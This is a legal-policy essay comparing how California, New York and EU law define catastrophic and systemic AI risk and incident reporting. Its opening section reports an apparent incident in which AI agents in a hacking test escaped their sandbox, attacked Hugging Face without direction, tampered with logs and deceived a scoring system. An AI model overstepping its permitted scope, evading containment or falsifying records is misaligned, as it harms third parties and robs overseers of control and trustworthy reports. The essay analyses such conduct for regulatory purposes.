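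**Unsupervised cyberattack.** The attack on Hugging Face fits this part of the definition. OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", and its automated monitors of models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved. The best counterargument is that OpenAI's staff had set up a hacking test and had some warning. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led them to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already using a message board. The staff advised that the run did not have to stop. But it is hard to find any meaningful oversight of the attack itself.

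The agents' written reasoning is also relevant to intent. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and noted that it might be outside the intended scope, while some others refused to take part. A prosecutor could use a similar note from a human hacker as evidence of intent. The clause probably doesn't require such evidence for a cyberattack, but the agents' reasoning suggests how a court might approach intent in a case of theft or extortion.

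The agents evaded control in the ordinary sense, since they left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. If control only means the ability to stop a model, OpenAI arguably never lost it, because it shut down the tests once it understood what was happening. But for more than a week it did not know that there was an attack to stop, so that ability was of little use. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about the possibility of loss-of-control incidents, which leaves open whether it regards this as one.

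The incident fits both pathways, but the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Without a death or injury, it could not be reportable as a loss of control or a theft of weights either, so the deception clause is the only remaining basis for reporting it.

California's SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably does not cover the OpenAI test described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The article reports that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test, but the statute's wording is narrower.

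It is less clear whether the incident meets two other requirements. The first is that the deception subverts OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to fool a scoring system, although tampering with logs comes closer. The second is that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. But the law also covers risks from developing and testing a model, and agents that can break into a company unsupervised and interfere with the records of what they did might do the same to a hospital. The argument that OpenAI had to report the incident is reasonable but not conclusive.

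State officials took the opposite view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August 10 hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. According to the transcript, he and the lawmakers discussed the casualty and dollar figures but not the deception clause. The investigators did not publish their findings about the logs until August 26. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that loss of control under SB 53 requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That is the test for a catastrophic risk, but a single injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable.

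State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The incident fits that bill's categories of autonomous behavior and failed technical controls, but the bill also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

The 72-hour reporting rule in the first RAISE Act could also have produced a much earlier warning. Agents in OpenAI's research systems first gained unauthorized internet access on May 26, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, so a report might have reached the state by the end of May. The rule would have helped little, though, if OpenAI had not recognized the danger. An internal team saw some of the activity at the time, but as late as July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant.

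OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion without requiring an injury, though the proposal concerns monitoring rather than a wider duty to report. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, an AI executive who thinks the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals but accepts that the safeguards may be necessary.

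The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report loss of control only when it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test, so a developer could argue that a similar event was exempt from reporting even if people had died.

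## Causation, likelihood and exclusions in the state definitions

The risk that a model contributes to thousands of deaths can fall outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk if the developer's part in the harm is too small, the harm is too unlikely, or a written exclusion applies. California's lawmakers changed the wording on all three points between SB 1047 and SB 53.

| Element | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | Present state laws |
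|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Harm "caused or materially enabled" | The same, plus a test for harm done by another person | Developer's activities will "materially contribute" |
| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk" | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| CBRN weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | "Expert-level assistance" in creation or release |
| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it | No exclusion | Excluded if public in substantially similar form |
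| Other software | Excluded if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do harm | No exclusion | Excluded if the model did not materially contribute to the harm |
| Federal government | Duties give way to conflicting federal contracts | No exclusion | Lawful activity excluded |

### Causing, enabling and contributing

A model causes harm when it does the damage itself, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers, and enables harm when it gives someone else the means to do it. None of the texts defines "materially", which lawyers generally use to mean "enough to matter".

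Supporters of SB 1047 expected courts to borrow from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", something without which the harm would not have happened. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin gives the example of an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. If access to the developer's model didn't help, the developer has not materially enabled the attack.

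*my takes on sb 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts rough numbers on this idea. A model that halves the cost of making a bioweapon probably has not contributed materially, because a determined terrorist would have paid the full price, but one that cuts the cost by a factor of 100 probably has. The first example is less convincing, because a group with $60,000 can't afford to make a $100,000 weapon but can afford one at half the price.

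The essay treats "materially contributing" as SB 1047's general standard, but the bill used those words only in its exclusion for other software. SB 53 moved them into the main definition, where they may well cover more than but-for causes. Suppose terrorists ask two companies' models for help with the same nerve agent, and either model's answers would have been enough. Neither model is a but-for cause, since the group would have succeeded with the other one, but it is natural to say both contributed. American courts have often taken this view when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone. It is also the better reading of SB 53, because otherwise each developer could escape the definition by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model.

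The contribution has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage matters if thieves copy a model from a badly guarded server and use it in an attack. The first RAISE Act left out development, so a developer could have argued that the act did not cover a model that escaped during training.

### Harm done by another person

The first RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's 2025 text, had an extra test for harm by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who follows a model's advice. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the actor's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. The conduct also had to be something that a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated.

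The word "probable" could have excluded most terrorism. Very few chatbot users would attempt mass murder, and most who tried would fail. A developer could therefore admit that an attack was possible and still deny that it was a probable consequence of releasing the model. A court might have read the word more loosely, but the text gave developers a good argument.

The requirement that the harm be preventable is odder, because it would most easily exclude the dangers that are hardest to prevent. If no known safeguard could stop users from getting weapons advice out of a model, the developer could argue that nobody could reasonably have prevented a resulting attack. The best reply is that leaving certain virology papers out of the training data would count as an alternative design.

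Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* rightly calls New York's test narrower than California's, but it reverses the last condition, saying the harm must be one that could *not* have been reasonably prevented. It also omits that the test applied only to harm done by another person.

New York dropped the test in 2026, but the State Senate's replacement text lets a large frontier developer assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This probably makes little difference to penalties, because they are for things like failing to report an incident, and proving that a terrorist caused the deaths would not excuse that failure.

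### Foreseeable, material and unreasonable risks

*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains an "unreasonable" risk as one that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This is circular, but tort law adds that a reasonable person weighs the danger against the benefits and the cost of precautions. *my takes on sb 1047* compares this to driving, where reasonable care does not require people to travel at 2 miles an hour, even though that would prevent nearly all fatal accidents. By this standard, a model that slightly raises the risk of terrorism but greatly speeds up medical research might pose only a reasonable risk.

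The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" does not obviously allow for weighing benefits. A danger that the developer can anticipate and that is large enough to matter remains a catastrophic risk even when releasing the model is clearly worthwhile. The difference from the older texts makes sense because they used their standard to ban releases, while SB 53 uses its own only to require disclosure, and people have good reason to want risks described even when they are worth taking.

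SB 53 does not set a numerical threshold for "material". It is more sensible to judge materiality by probability and severity together than by probability alone. Suppose a company estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leading to an attack that kills 20,000 people. That amounts to two expected deaths a year, with a small chance of a historic disaster, and most people would want to know about it even if the company called the chance remote.

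Foreseeability depends on what the developer could have known at the time. *my takes on sb 1047* describes a hypothetical company that tests an open model thoroughly and releases it. Years later, someone discovers a much better way to build tools around the model and uses the improved system to make a bioweapon. The essay concludes that the company would not have been liable under SB 1047, and by a similar argument the risk would be unforeseeable under SB 53. But developers know that people keep finding ways to get more out of released models, so they can foresee some improvement even if they can't predict the particular breakthrough.

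It is also unclear whether a developer should judge the risk with its safeguards in place. The definition concerns what the developer's activities "will" contribute to, which suggests that safeguards count. But the developer must also set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and describe the mitigations it applies. The two provisions are easiest to reconcile if the developer first assesses what the model could do without safeguards. Otherwise, a developer that trusted its safeguards could report no catastrophic risk without explaining why they were good enough.

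Tort law applies alongside these standards. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that AI developers already had a duty of reasonable care, which SB 1047 would largely have clarified. Victims may therefore be able to sue over a disaster outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Expert-level help with weapons

The weapons pathway covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act referred to the "creation or use" of such a weapon and did not specify how good the model's help had to be.

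"Expert-level" could describe the advice or its effect on the recipient. Suppose a model teaches a novice to make a crude chemical weapon that any chemistry student could design, and the weapon kills 120 people. The advice itself is not expert-level, so the attack probably falls outside the current definition. The older texts would have covered it if the model materially enabled the attack, although the first RAISE Act would also have required that the novice's conduct be a probable consequence of the developer's activities.

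The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives some support to the first sense in its September 2025 analysis, which says that each pathway represents something that would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. Making a crude weapon did not require that knowledge. But a model that corrects a novice's mistakes may be giving help that previously only an expert could give, even if each answer is simple.

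The change from "use" to "release" may have created another gap, this one for nuclear weapons. If terrorists steal a finished bomb and a model helps them get past its locks, the model has not helped create the weapon, and "release" is an odd word for detonating it, though it fits a gas or a virus. A court would probably include the attack anyway, because the pathway expressly covers nuclear weapons and "creation" alone would leave out one of the most obvious ways to use them.

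A weapon also differs from a dangerous substance. If a model helps a vaccine laboratory alter a virus and the virus escapes by accident, the laboratory has not created a weapon in the ordinary sense, even if thousands die.

The law would probably not cover the system in the committee's chemical weapons example. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A system built only to design molecules lacks the "generality of output" of a foundation model.

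### Information that is already public

The current laws exclude risks from information that a model outputs if the information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The purpose is to leave out dangers that the model does not increase. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the example of "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable".

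SB 1047 had excluded only information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably obtain. Calvin explains that the exclusion would therefore not have covered a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. SB 53 dropped the "ordinary person" standard and added the requirement that the public information be in a similar form, so it is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model combines scattered public facts into a usable plan.

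The better reading is that the exclusion does not cover a plan that only the model has put together. A developer could argue that each fact in the plan is public and that the law excludes "information" however the model arranges it, but this would make the words "in a substantially similar form" almost pointless. The committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students with chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to make them and found DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. Even if every detail was online, there may have been no public source that contained the whole plan. The committee's comparison of models with search engines also rests on a model's ability to "synthesize" information.

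The exclusion is harder to apply when the whole plan is in one public but highly technical paper. If the model only translates the paper from German, the result is probably similar enough for the exclusion to apply. The exclusion probably doesn't apply if the model turns the paper into a beginner's course, fills in missing steps and answers questions about failed experiments. SB 1047 was clearer in one respect, because its test depended explicitly on what an ordinary person could obtain.

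Some commenters on *my takes on sb 1047* thought the older exclusion was too narrow. One compared a model to a teacher whose bioengineering videos help thousands of students and one murderer, and argued that since society would not hold the teacher liable, it should not hold the model's developer liable either. Another replied that a model is more like a private tutor, whose conversations with the murderer would deserve investigation. The objection is much weaker against SB 53, which does not make developers liable for such harms.

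The same discussion exposed a loophole in SB 1047. The bill counted smaller AI models as public sources, and one commenter observed that these already made nearly all existing information accessible to ordinary people. SB 53 closes this loophole by not counting any foundation model as a source, but it may have left another. If someone tricks a model into writing a complete weapons plan and posts it on a website, the website is literally a source other than a foundation model, so the developer could claim the exclusion for a plan its own model wrote. The text doesn't settle whether the model is still the source in that case, though a court could reasonably find that it is.

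### Combinations with other software

The exclusion for other software applies when a frontier model caused harm "in combination with other software" but did not materially contribute to it. The exclusion adds very little to SB 53, since the main definition already requires the developer's activities to contribute materially to the harm.

The clause had a clearer purpose in SB 1047. The bill defined a "covered model derivative" to include any copy of a model combined with other software. Without the exclusion, a developer might have been responsible for harmful products that merely contained its model. SB 53 dropped the term "derivative" but kept a version of the exclusion.

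Suppose criminals connect a frontier model to a separate hacking program and shut down several power stations. If the program does the hacking and the model only translates the ransom note, the exclusion applies. If the model selects the program's targets and fixes the program when it fails, the model has contributed materially. A frontier model also contributes materially if it operates a specialized molecule-design system for a novice who could not use that system alone. The law covers the frontier model's help even though it does not cover the specialized system.

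Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that SB 53 still did not reflect how other companies adapt and fine-tune models. They wanted the law to state that a developer has no obligations for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. The exclusion does not do this, because fine-tuning changes the model itself rather than combining it with other software. The original developer could still argue that its contribution was immaterial, but that would be difficult if the modification only removed safeguards from abilities the developer had created.

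### Lawful activity of the federal government

The current laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The committee lists this among the exemptions added to address opposition but does not explain it. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener's staff to explain the late amendments to SB 53, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer.

A likely reason for excluding federal activity is that the US Constitution limits states' power to regulate federal operations. A company that had to tell California about risks from military uses of its model might also have to disclose secrets. SB 1047 had a narrower exception for federal work. It lifted its main duties only where they would "strictly conflict" with a federal contract, and those duties still applied to other uses of the same model.

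The broader exclusion is open to objection because the military is one of the users most likely to connect a model to lethal force. The exclusion removes risks to the public from a developer's assessment because of who creates them, even if otherwise identical risks would count.

The exclusion does not exempt the model itself. Suppose a federal laboratory lawfully uses a model to study defenses against nerve agents, and an employee secretly uses it to make one. The employee's crime is not lawful federal activity, so the developer would still have to consider the risk. The exclusion also does not cover state or foreign governments.

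### New York's universities and Empire AI

New York also exempts some institutions from the whole act. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The Empire AI consortium (a state-backed group of research institutions that share computing power) and its associated institute are also exempt, and their exemption is not limited to research.

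The first RAISE Act exempted academic research at accredited universities anywhere. Under the current text, a university in Massachusetts that trains a frontier model and makes it available in New York must comply, and it could count as a large frontier developer if its revenue is high enough. California's definition of a frontier developer has no academic exception.

The university exemption could leave nobody responsible for a model. Suppose a New York university trains a frontier model for research and sells all rights to a startup. The startup did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer, and the university can say its work was academic. The first version of the RAISE Act prevented this by treating a buyer of full rights as the large developer. The current text has no such rule.

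### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US authorities attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group. The breach began in June and involved a fake job interview, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets.

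The loss easily exceeds $1 billion. Cryptocurrency is intangible property, and the equity rule does not matter because the hackers took the assets themselves. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) describes a partial recovery, with about $5.1 billion still unrecovered. Binance said that 98 percent of the affected token assets had been replenished by October 31. If Binance paid for this itself, the loss moved from its customers to the exchange but did not disappear. The theft also probably satisfies the single-incident rule, since the hackers took the funds within minutes.

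The definition applies only if the AI tool ran on a frontier model. Even then, it is hard to find a pathway that fits. The attack did not involve a CBRN weapon. People planned the campaign over several months, so the unsupervised-crime clause probably doesn't fit, unless the tool carried out a crucial part of the attack without meaningful supervision. Binance, as the user, lost control of its tool, but it lost control to the hackers, so the tool did not obviously *evade* control.

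Causation is also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) reports security executive Ori Segal's view that the attack's other steps needed no AI. The tool's contribution could still be material, because one step can be essential to a plan. But if the hackers could easily have reached the engineers some other way, a developer would have a good argument that its model made little difference.

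A developer could probably foresee that hackers would try to take over AI tools with access to valuable systems. The public-information exclusion would not protect the developer if the tool gave the hackers access rather than published facts. The software exclusion might apply if the weakness lay entirely in the permissions that Binance gave the tool. The federal exclusion is irrelevant to a theft by North Korea. On the known facts, the theft, one of the largest in history, probably does not meet the definition, mainly because people directed it.

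### The strike on a school in Minab

A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike partly on over-reliance on AI, and also on outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

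Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Nobody has established that a model chose the school as a target or contributed materially to the mistake.

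The strike killed more than 50 people, which exceeds SB 53's threshold, and the law was already in effect. But even if Claude had a large role, the strike would probably not fit any of the law's pathways. It did not involve a CBRN weapon, and nothing established so far suggests that a model evaded control. At more than 1,000 targets in a day, or at least one every minute and a half, a human's approval might not always have been meaningful oversight. But the unsupervised-crime clause also requires one of the listed crimes, and mistaking a school for a military target would not usually be murder.

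The developer might well have foreseen that a targeting system could misidentify a building. But if the strike was lawful, the federal exclusion would apply even if all the other elements were present. The exclusions for public information and for other software would not obviously apply, though the second might if Palantir's software, rather than Claude, caused the error.

If the strike was unlawful, the federal exclusion would not apply. Whether the strike was lawful may depend on what commanders knew and what precautions they took, and much of that evidence is likely to be classified. Lawfulness is even harder for a developer to judge, because it must assess the risk before any strike takes place. The exclusion does not require the developer to assume that the government will always act lawfully. If unlawful use of a model is foreseeable, the developer still has to consider it.

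## "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers "systemic risk", which depends on how advanced a model is and how widely its effects could spread. A risk can qualify even if it threatens nobody's life or property.

### The definition

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact must come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

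The word "specific" limits the definition to dangers that advanced models add. If a five-year-old model could write fraudulent emails just as well, the risk from those emails is not systemic. This resembles the idea of marginal risk behind California's law, and it has partly the same effect as the states' exclusion for public information. A danger should count if advanced models make it substantially worse, even if other technologies also pose it. People made chemical weapons and hacked computers long before AI, so covering only dangers unique to AI would exclude risks that the Commission plainly means to include.

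This rule about weapons and hacking refers to the market because of the act's legal basis. Article 1, in AGORA's copy, gives the act's first purpose as improving "the functioning of the internal market". Under the definition, harm to health, safety or rights is one way of affecting that market, so a regulator probably doesn't have to prove separate commercial damage.

The other way a model can pose a systemic risk is through its reach. Being used by many businesses is not enough on its own, because every risk under the act involves some possible harm.

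The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through businesses that build products on it, to the people who use them. If 3,000 medical apps rely on one model that gives wrong advice about a common drug, every app inherits the error, and the harm clearly spreads along the chain. A single nerve-agent attack fits less well, because it happens once and in one place. It counts as spreading along the chain only if what spreads is the model's ability to help attackers, which becomes available through each product built on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents among the risks that the rules address, so the Commission must accept some such reading.

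### Which models the rules cover

The act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls this definition recursive, because the standard moves whenever the leading models improve. A model that can help design a pathogen may fall far behind the leading models within two years without becoming less dangerous.

The European Commission acknowledges in its published answers that the set of covered models will change, partly because society may adapt to more advanced models. This is a reasonable hope for some risks, such as a style of deception that people may learn to recognize, but people can't learn to resist a new virus in the same way.

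The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which makes the test easier to apply. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be in the EU's strictest class but is not a frontier model in California. The Commission estimates that training a model at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros. According to Carey, about 25 models were above it in 2025.

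A provider, the EU's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. A company would have a good case if an expensive training run produced a model no better than much smaller ones, but probably not if the model was very capable and had excellent safeguards.

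The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Carey objects that the annex doesn't explain how to weigh these criteria. But the power fills a gap in the state laws, since no official in California can classify a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model, even if it proves dangerous.

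Publishing a model's weights for anyone to use does not remove the model from the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source models with systemic risk are still subject to the additional duties.

### The Code of Practice's four named risks

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without listing them. The list comes from a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission released on July 10, 2025, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The part that matters here is the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). It names four risks that every company signing it must assess for every model in the class:

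- **CBRN:** helping people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) observe that the loss need not be irreversible.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

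The first item is broader than the weapons pathway in the state laws because it includes accidents, such as the escape of an altered virus from a vaccine laboratory.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from the five interests in the act's definition, such as public health, and consider what their model can do, how it tends to behave and how people will use it. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if it has features such as harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse or can be inflicted by a few people on many, but none of these features is essential.

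Suppose a company finds that its model, which millions of teenagers use as a companion, makes some of them more likely to hurt themselves. This isn't one of the four named risks, but it is a foreseeable negative effect on public health, and it reaches users through many apps. The company could argue that weaker chatbots have the same effect, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument is unconvincing if the newer model harms more people because it is much better at winning their trust. But the company is the first to judge whether the risk is systemic, and it has an interest in deciding that it isn't, because that means less work.

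Carey raises a similar concern about fundamental rights. A draft of the Code moved them from the risks companies had to consider to a list for "potential consideration", and Carey expects companies to favor risks they can measure with technical tests. The final version still leaves discrimination and privacy outside the four named risks. The Commission's August 2026 notice mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside those four, so readers might assume the Code treats them all alike.

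### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code requires signatories to keep their systemic risks "acceptable", but each signatory proposes its own definition of acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four named dangers, mainly in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

For cyber offence, a company might put models that can only exploit known weaknesses in the first tier, models that can find new weaknesses with an expert's help in the second, and models that can break into a well-defended organisation unaided in the third. It might decide that the second tier is acceptable if it monitors users closely, and that the third is not acceptable with any of its current safeguards. It must then test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is not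 acceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access.

The Code sets no maximum number of expected deaths, so two careful companies could accept quite different levels of risk. Carey criticizes this arrangement because the companies that create the risks were among the more than a thousand participants who helped write the Code. California also lets developers choose their own thresholds.

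The EU has stronger checks on that choice. Signatories to the Code of Practice must generally use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Before releasing a model, they must also send a report on its risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. If the office disagrees with the company's conclusion, it can test the model itself and demand changes.

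A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55, and it can show this by other adequate means. Signing does not guarantee compliance.

### Serious incidents

Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
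- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Incidents can therefore be very small compared with the risks the same companies have to assess, and they needn't involve a model escaping anyone's control. If a model did escape and destroyed $900 million worth of equipment but hurt nobody, that would count as serious harm to property, though it usually wouldn't be reportable in California.

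Under the Code, a signatory must make a first report within two days if its model may have led to the infrastructure disruption described above. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining kinds of harm. For these models, Article 55 of the act requires only a report "without undue delay", although BCLP describes the two-day and five-day deadlines as the act's own.

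Unlike the state laws, the category of cybersecurity breaches includes thefts of a model's weights that hurt nobody. It also includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

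### Differences from the state laws

| Question | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How large must the harm be? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses | A "significant impact" on the EU market, with no figure |
| What does the law protect? | Life, health and property | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
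| How can the harm come about? | Three listed pathways | In any way, though signatories to the Code must always assess four named risks |
| Must it come from a single incident? | Yes | No |
| Who decides which models count? | The law, through a fixed training threshold | The law presumes, the provider can object and the Commission can add models |
| What if the risk is too high? | The developer must disclose it and follow its own framework | The provider must reduce it, and the Commission can restrict or recall the model |

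The act can cover gradual harm much more easily because it has no single-incident rule. EU regulators would not have to decide whether a model's attacks on ten hospitals were one incident or ten. A model that slowly put a million people out of work might also pose a systemic risk, since mass unemployment is a negative effect on society as a whole. The provider could answer that job losses from better technology are ordinary economic change, not a harm in the act's sense. The text doesn't settle this, and the four named risks don't include unemployment.

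This breadth gives both companies and officials more discretion. A developer in California can estimate casualties, whereas a provider in the EU has to judge what is "significant", and the Commission may disagree.

### Manipulating an election

Suppose a political group uses a general-purpose model to run 100,000 fake social media accounts before a national election in an EU country. For six months, the accounts hold private conversations with four million voters, and the model tailors false claims to each person's fears. The group's candidate wins narrowly. The campaign causes no deaths or loss of property.

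The state laws do not cover this harm, because an election is not property and there are no casualties. Even if riots after the result killed 60 people, none of the listed pathways would fit, because the campaign involved no weapon or cyberattack, people directed it, and deceiving voters is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. If a model had escaped and run the campaign by itself, the evading-control pathway would fit, but without the riots the harm would not meet the severity threshold. A developer could therefore know that its model was ideal for such campaigns and have no duty to assess or disclose this as a catastrophic risk.

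In the EU, a company that had signed the Code would have to assess the danger before release, because harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four named risks. A company that hadn't signed would have to apply the act's definition of systemic risk. The campaign affects society as a whole, and recital 110, in the act's explanatory preamble, mentions negative effects on democratic processes. The harm can also spread at scale, since anyone with access to the model could run a similar campaign.

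The hardest part is again the word "specific". Propagandists have used fake accounts for years, and a much older model can write a misleading post. But holding four million separate conversations, remembering each voter and changing tactics when an argument fails would be very hard without an advanced model. If tests showed that cheap older models could do this equally well, the company would have a good argument that the risk was not systemic.

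The company would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. It might compare how much conversations with the model and ordinary campaign leaflets shift volunteers' opinions, and check how many fake accounts its monitoring catches. It could conclude that the remaining risk was low enough and lawfully release the model. The AI Office could disagree and require stronger safeguards, but the act does not guarantee that the company or the AI Office would prevent the campaign.

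The campaign might not count as a serious incident even after it had happened, because a distorted election is not one of the four results listed in Article 3(49). The result most likely to apply is the one for fundamental rights, which requires a breach of obligations under EU law. Illegally collecting data on voters' political opinions would probably be enough. The campaign might also breach the act's separate ban on harmfully manipulative AI systems. But if the group used only what voters chose to tell it and broke no such rule, the provider might have to assess the risk of such a campaign without having to report one that succeeded.

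If all four million voters lived in Ohio, the damage would hardly affect the EU market. But a provider that offered the model in Europe would still have to consider the risk, because someone could use the model the same way there.

### A term from finance

In finance, systemic risk usually means the danger that one failure will bring down a whole system, as when a bank collapses and ruins the banks that lent to it. Carey argues that the AI Act stretches the term too far. Most of the harms the Act covers come from the way models interact with society, and don't spread from one part of a system to another. Regulators also have few AI disasters to learn from, whereas they can study past banking crises.

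Borrowing the term from finance causes few legal problems, because the act defines it separately. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, uses "systemic risk" without defining it. The term was also already used outside finance. Carey notes that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, applied it to health, transport and telecommunications in 2003. Some AI risks do resemble systemic risk in finance. If most banks used the same model to judge loans, one error could make them all lend badly at once.

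But the name is misleading for other risks. Few people would guess that "systemic risk" includes helping one terrorist make one chemical weapon.

### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

Carey also objects to using training computation as a sign of danger. A model below 10^25 operations could be dangerous if someone installed it in critical infrastructure, while a model above the threshold might pose no systemic risk. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, without adding to the training total.

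The best defense of the threshold is that it only creates a presumption. Providers can contest it, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Companies can also estimate computation before training ends, which gives it a practical advantage over tests of ability. The act's preamble says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, and the Commission can change the figure if it no longer predicts them well.

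This reply works only if the Commission notices the dangerous smaller models. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and they would have to find such models without an automatic notification.

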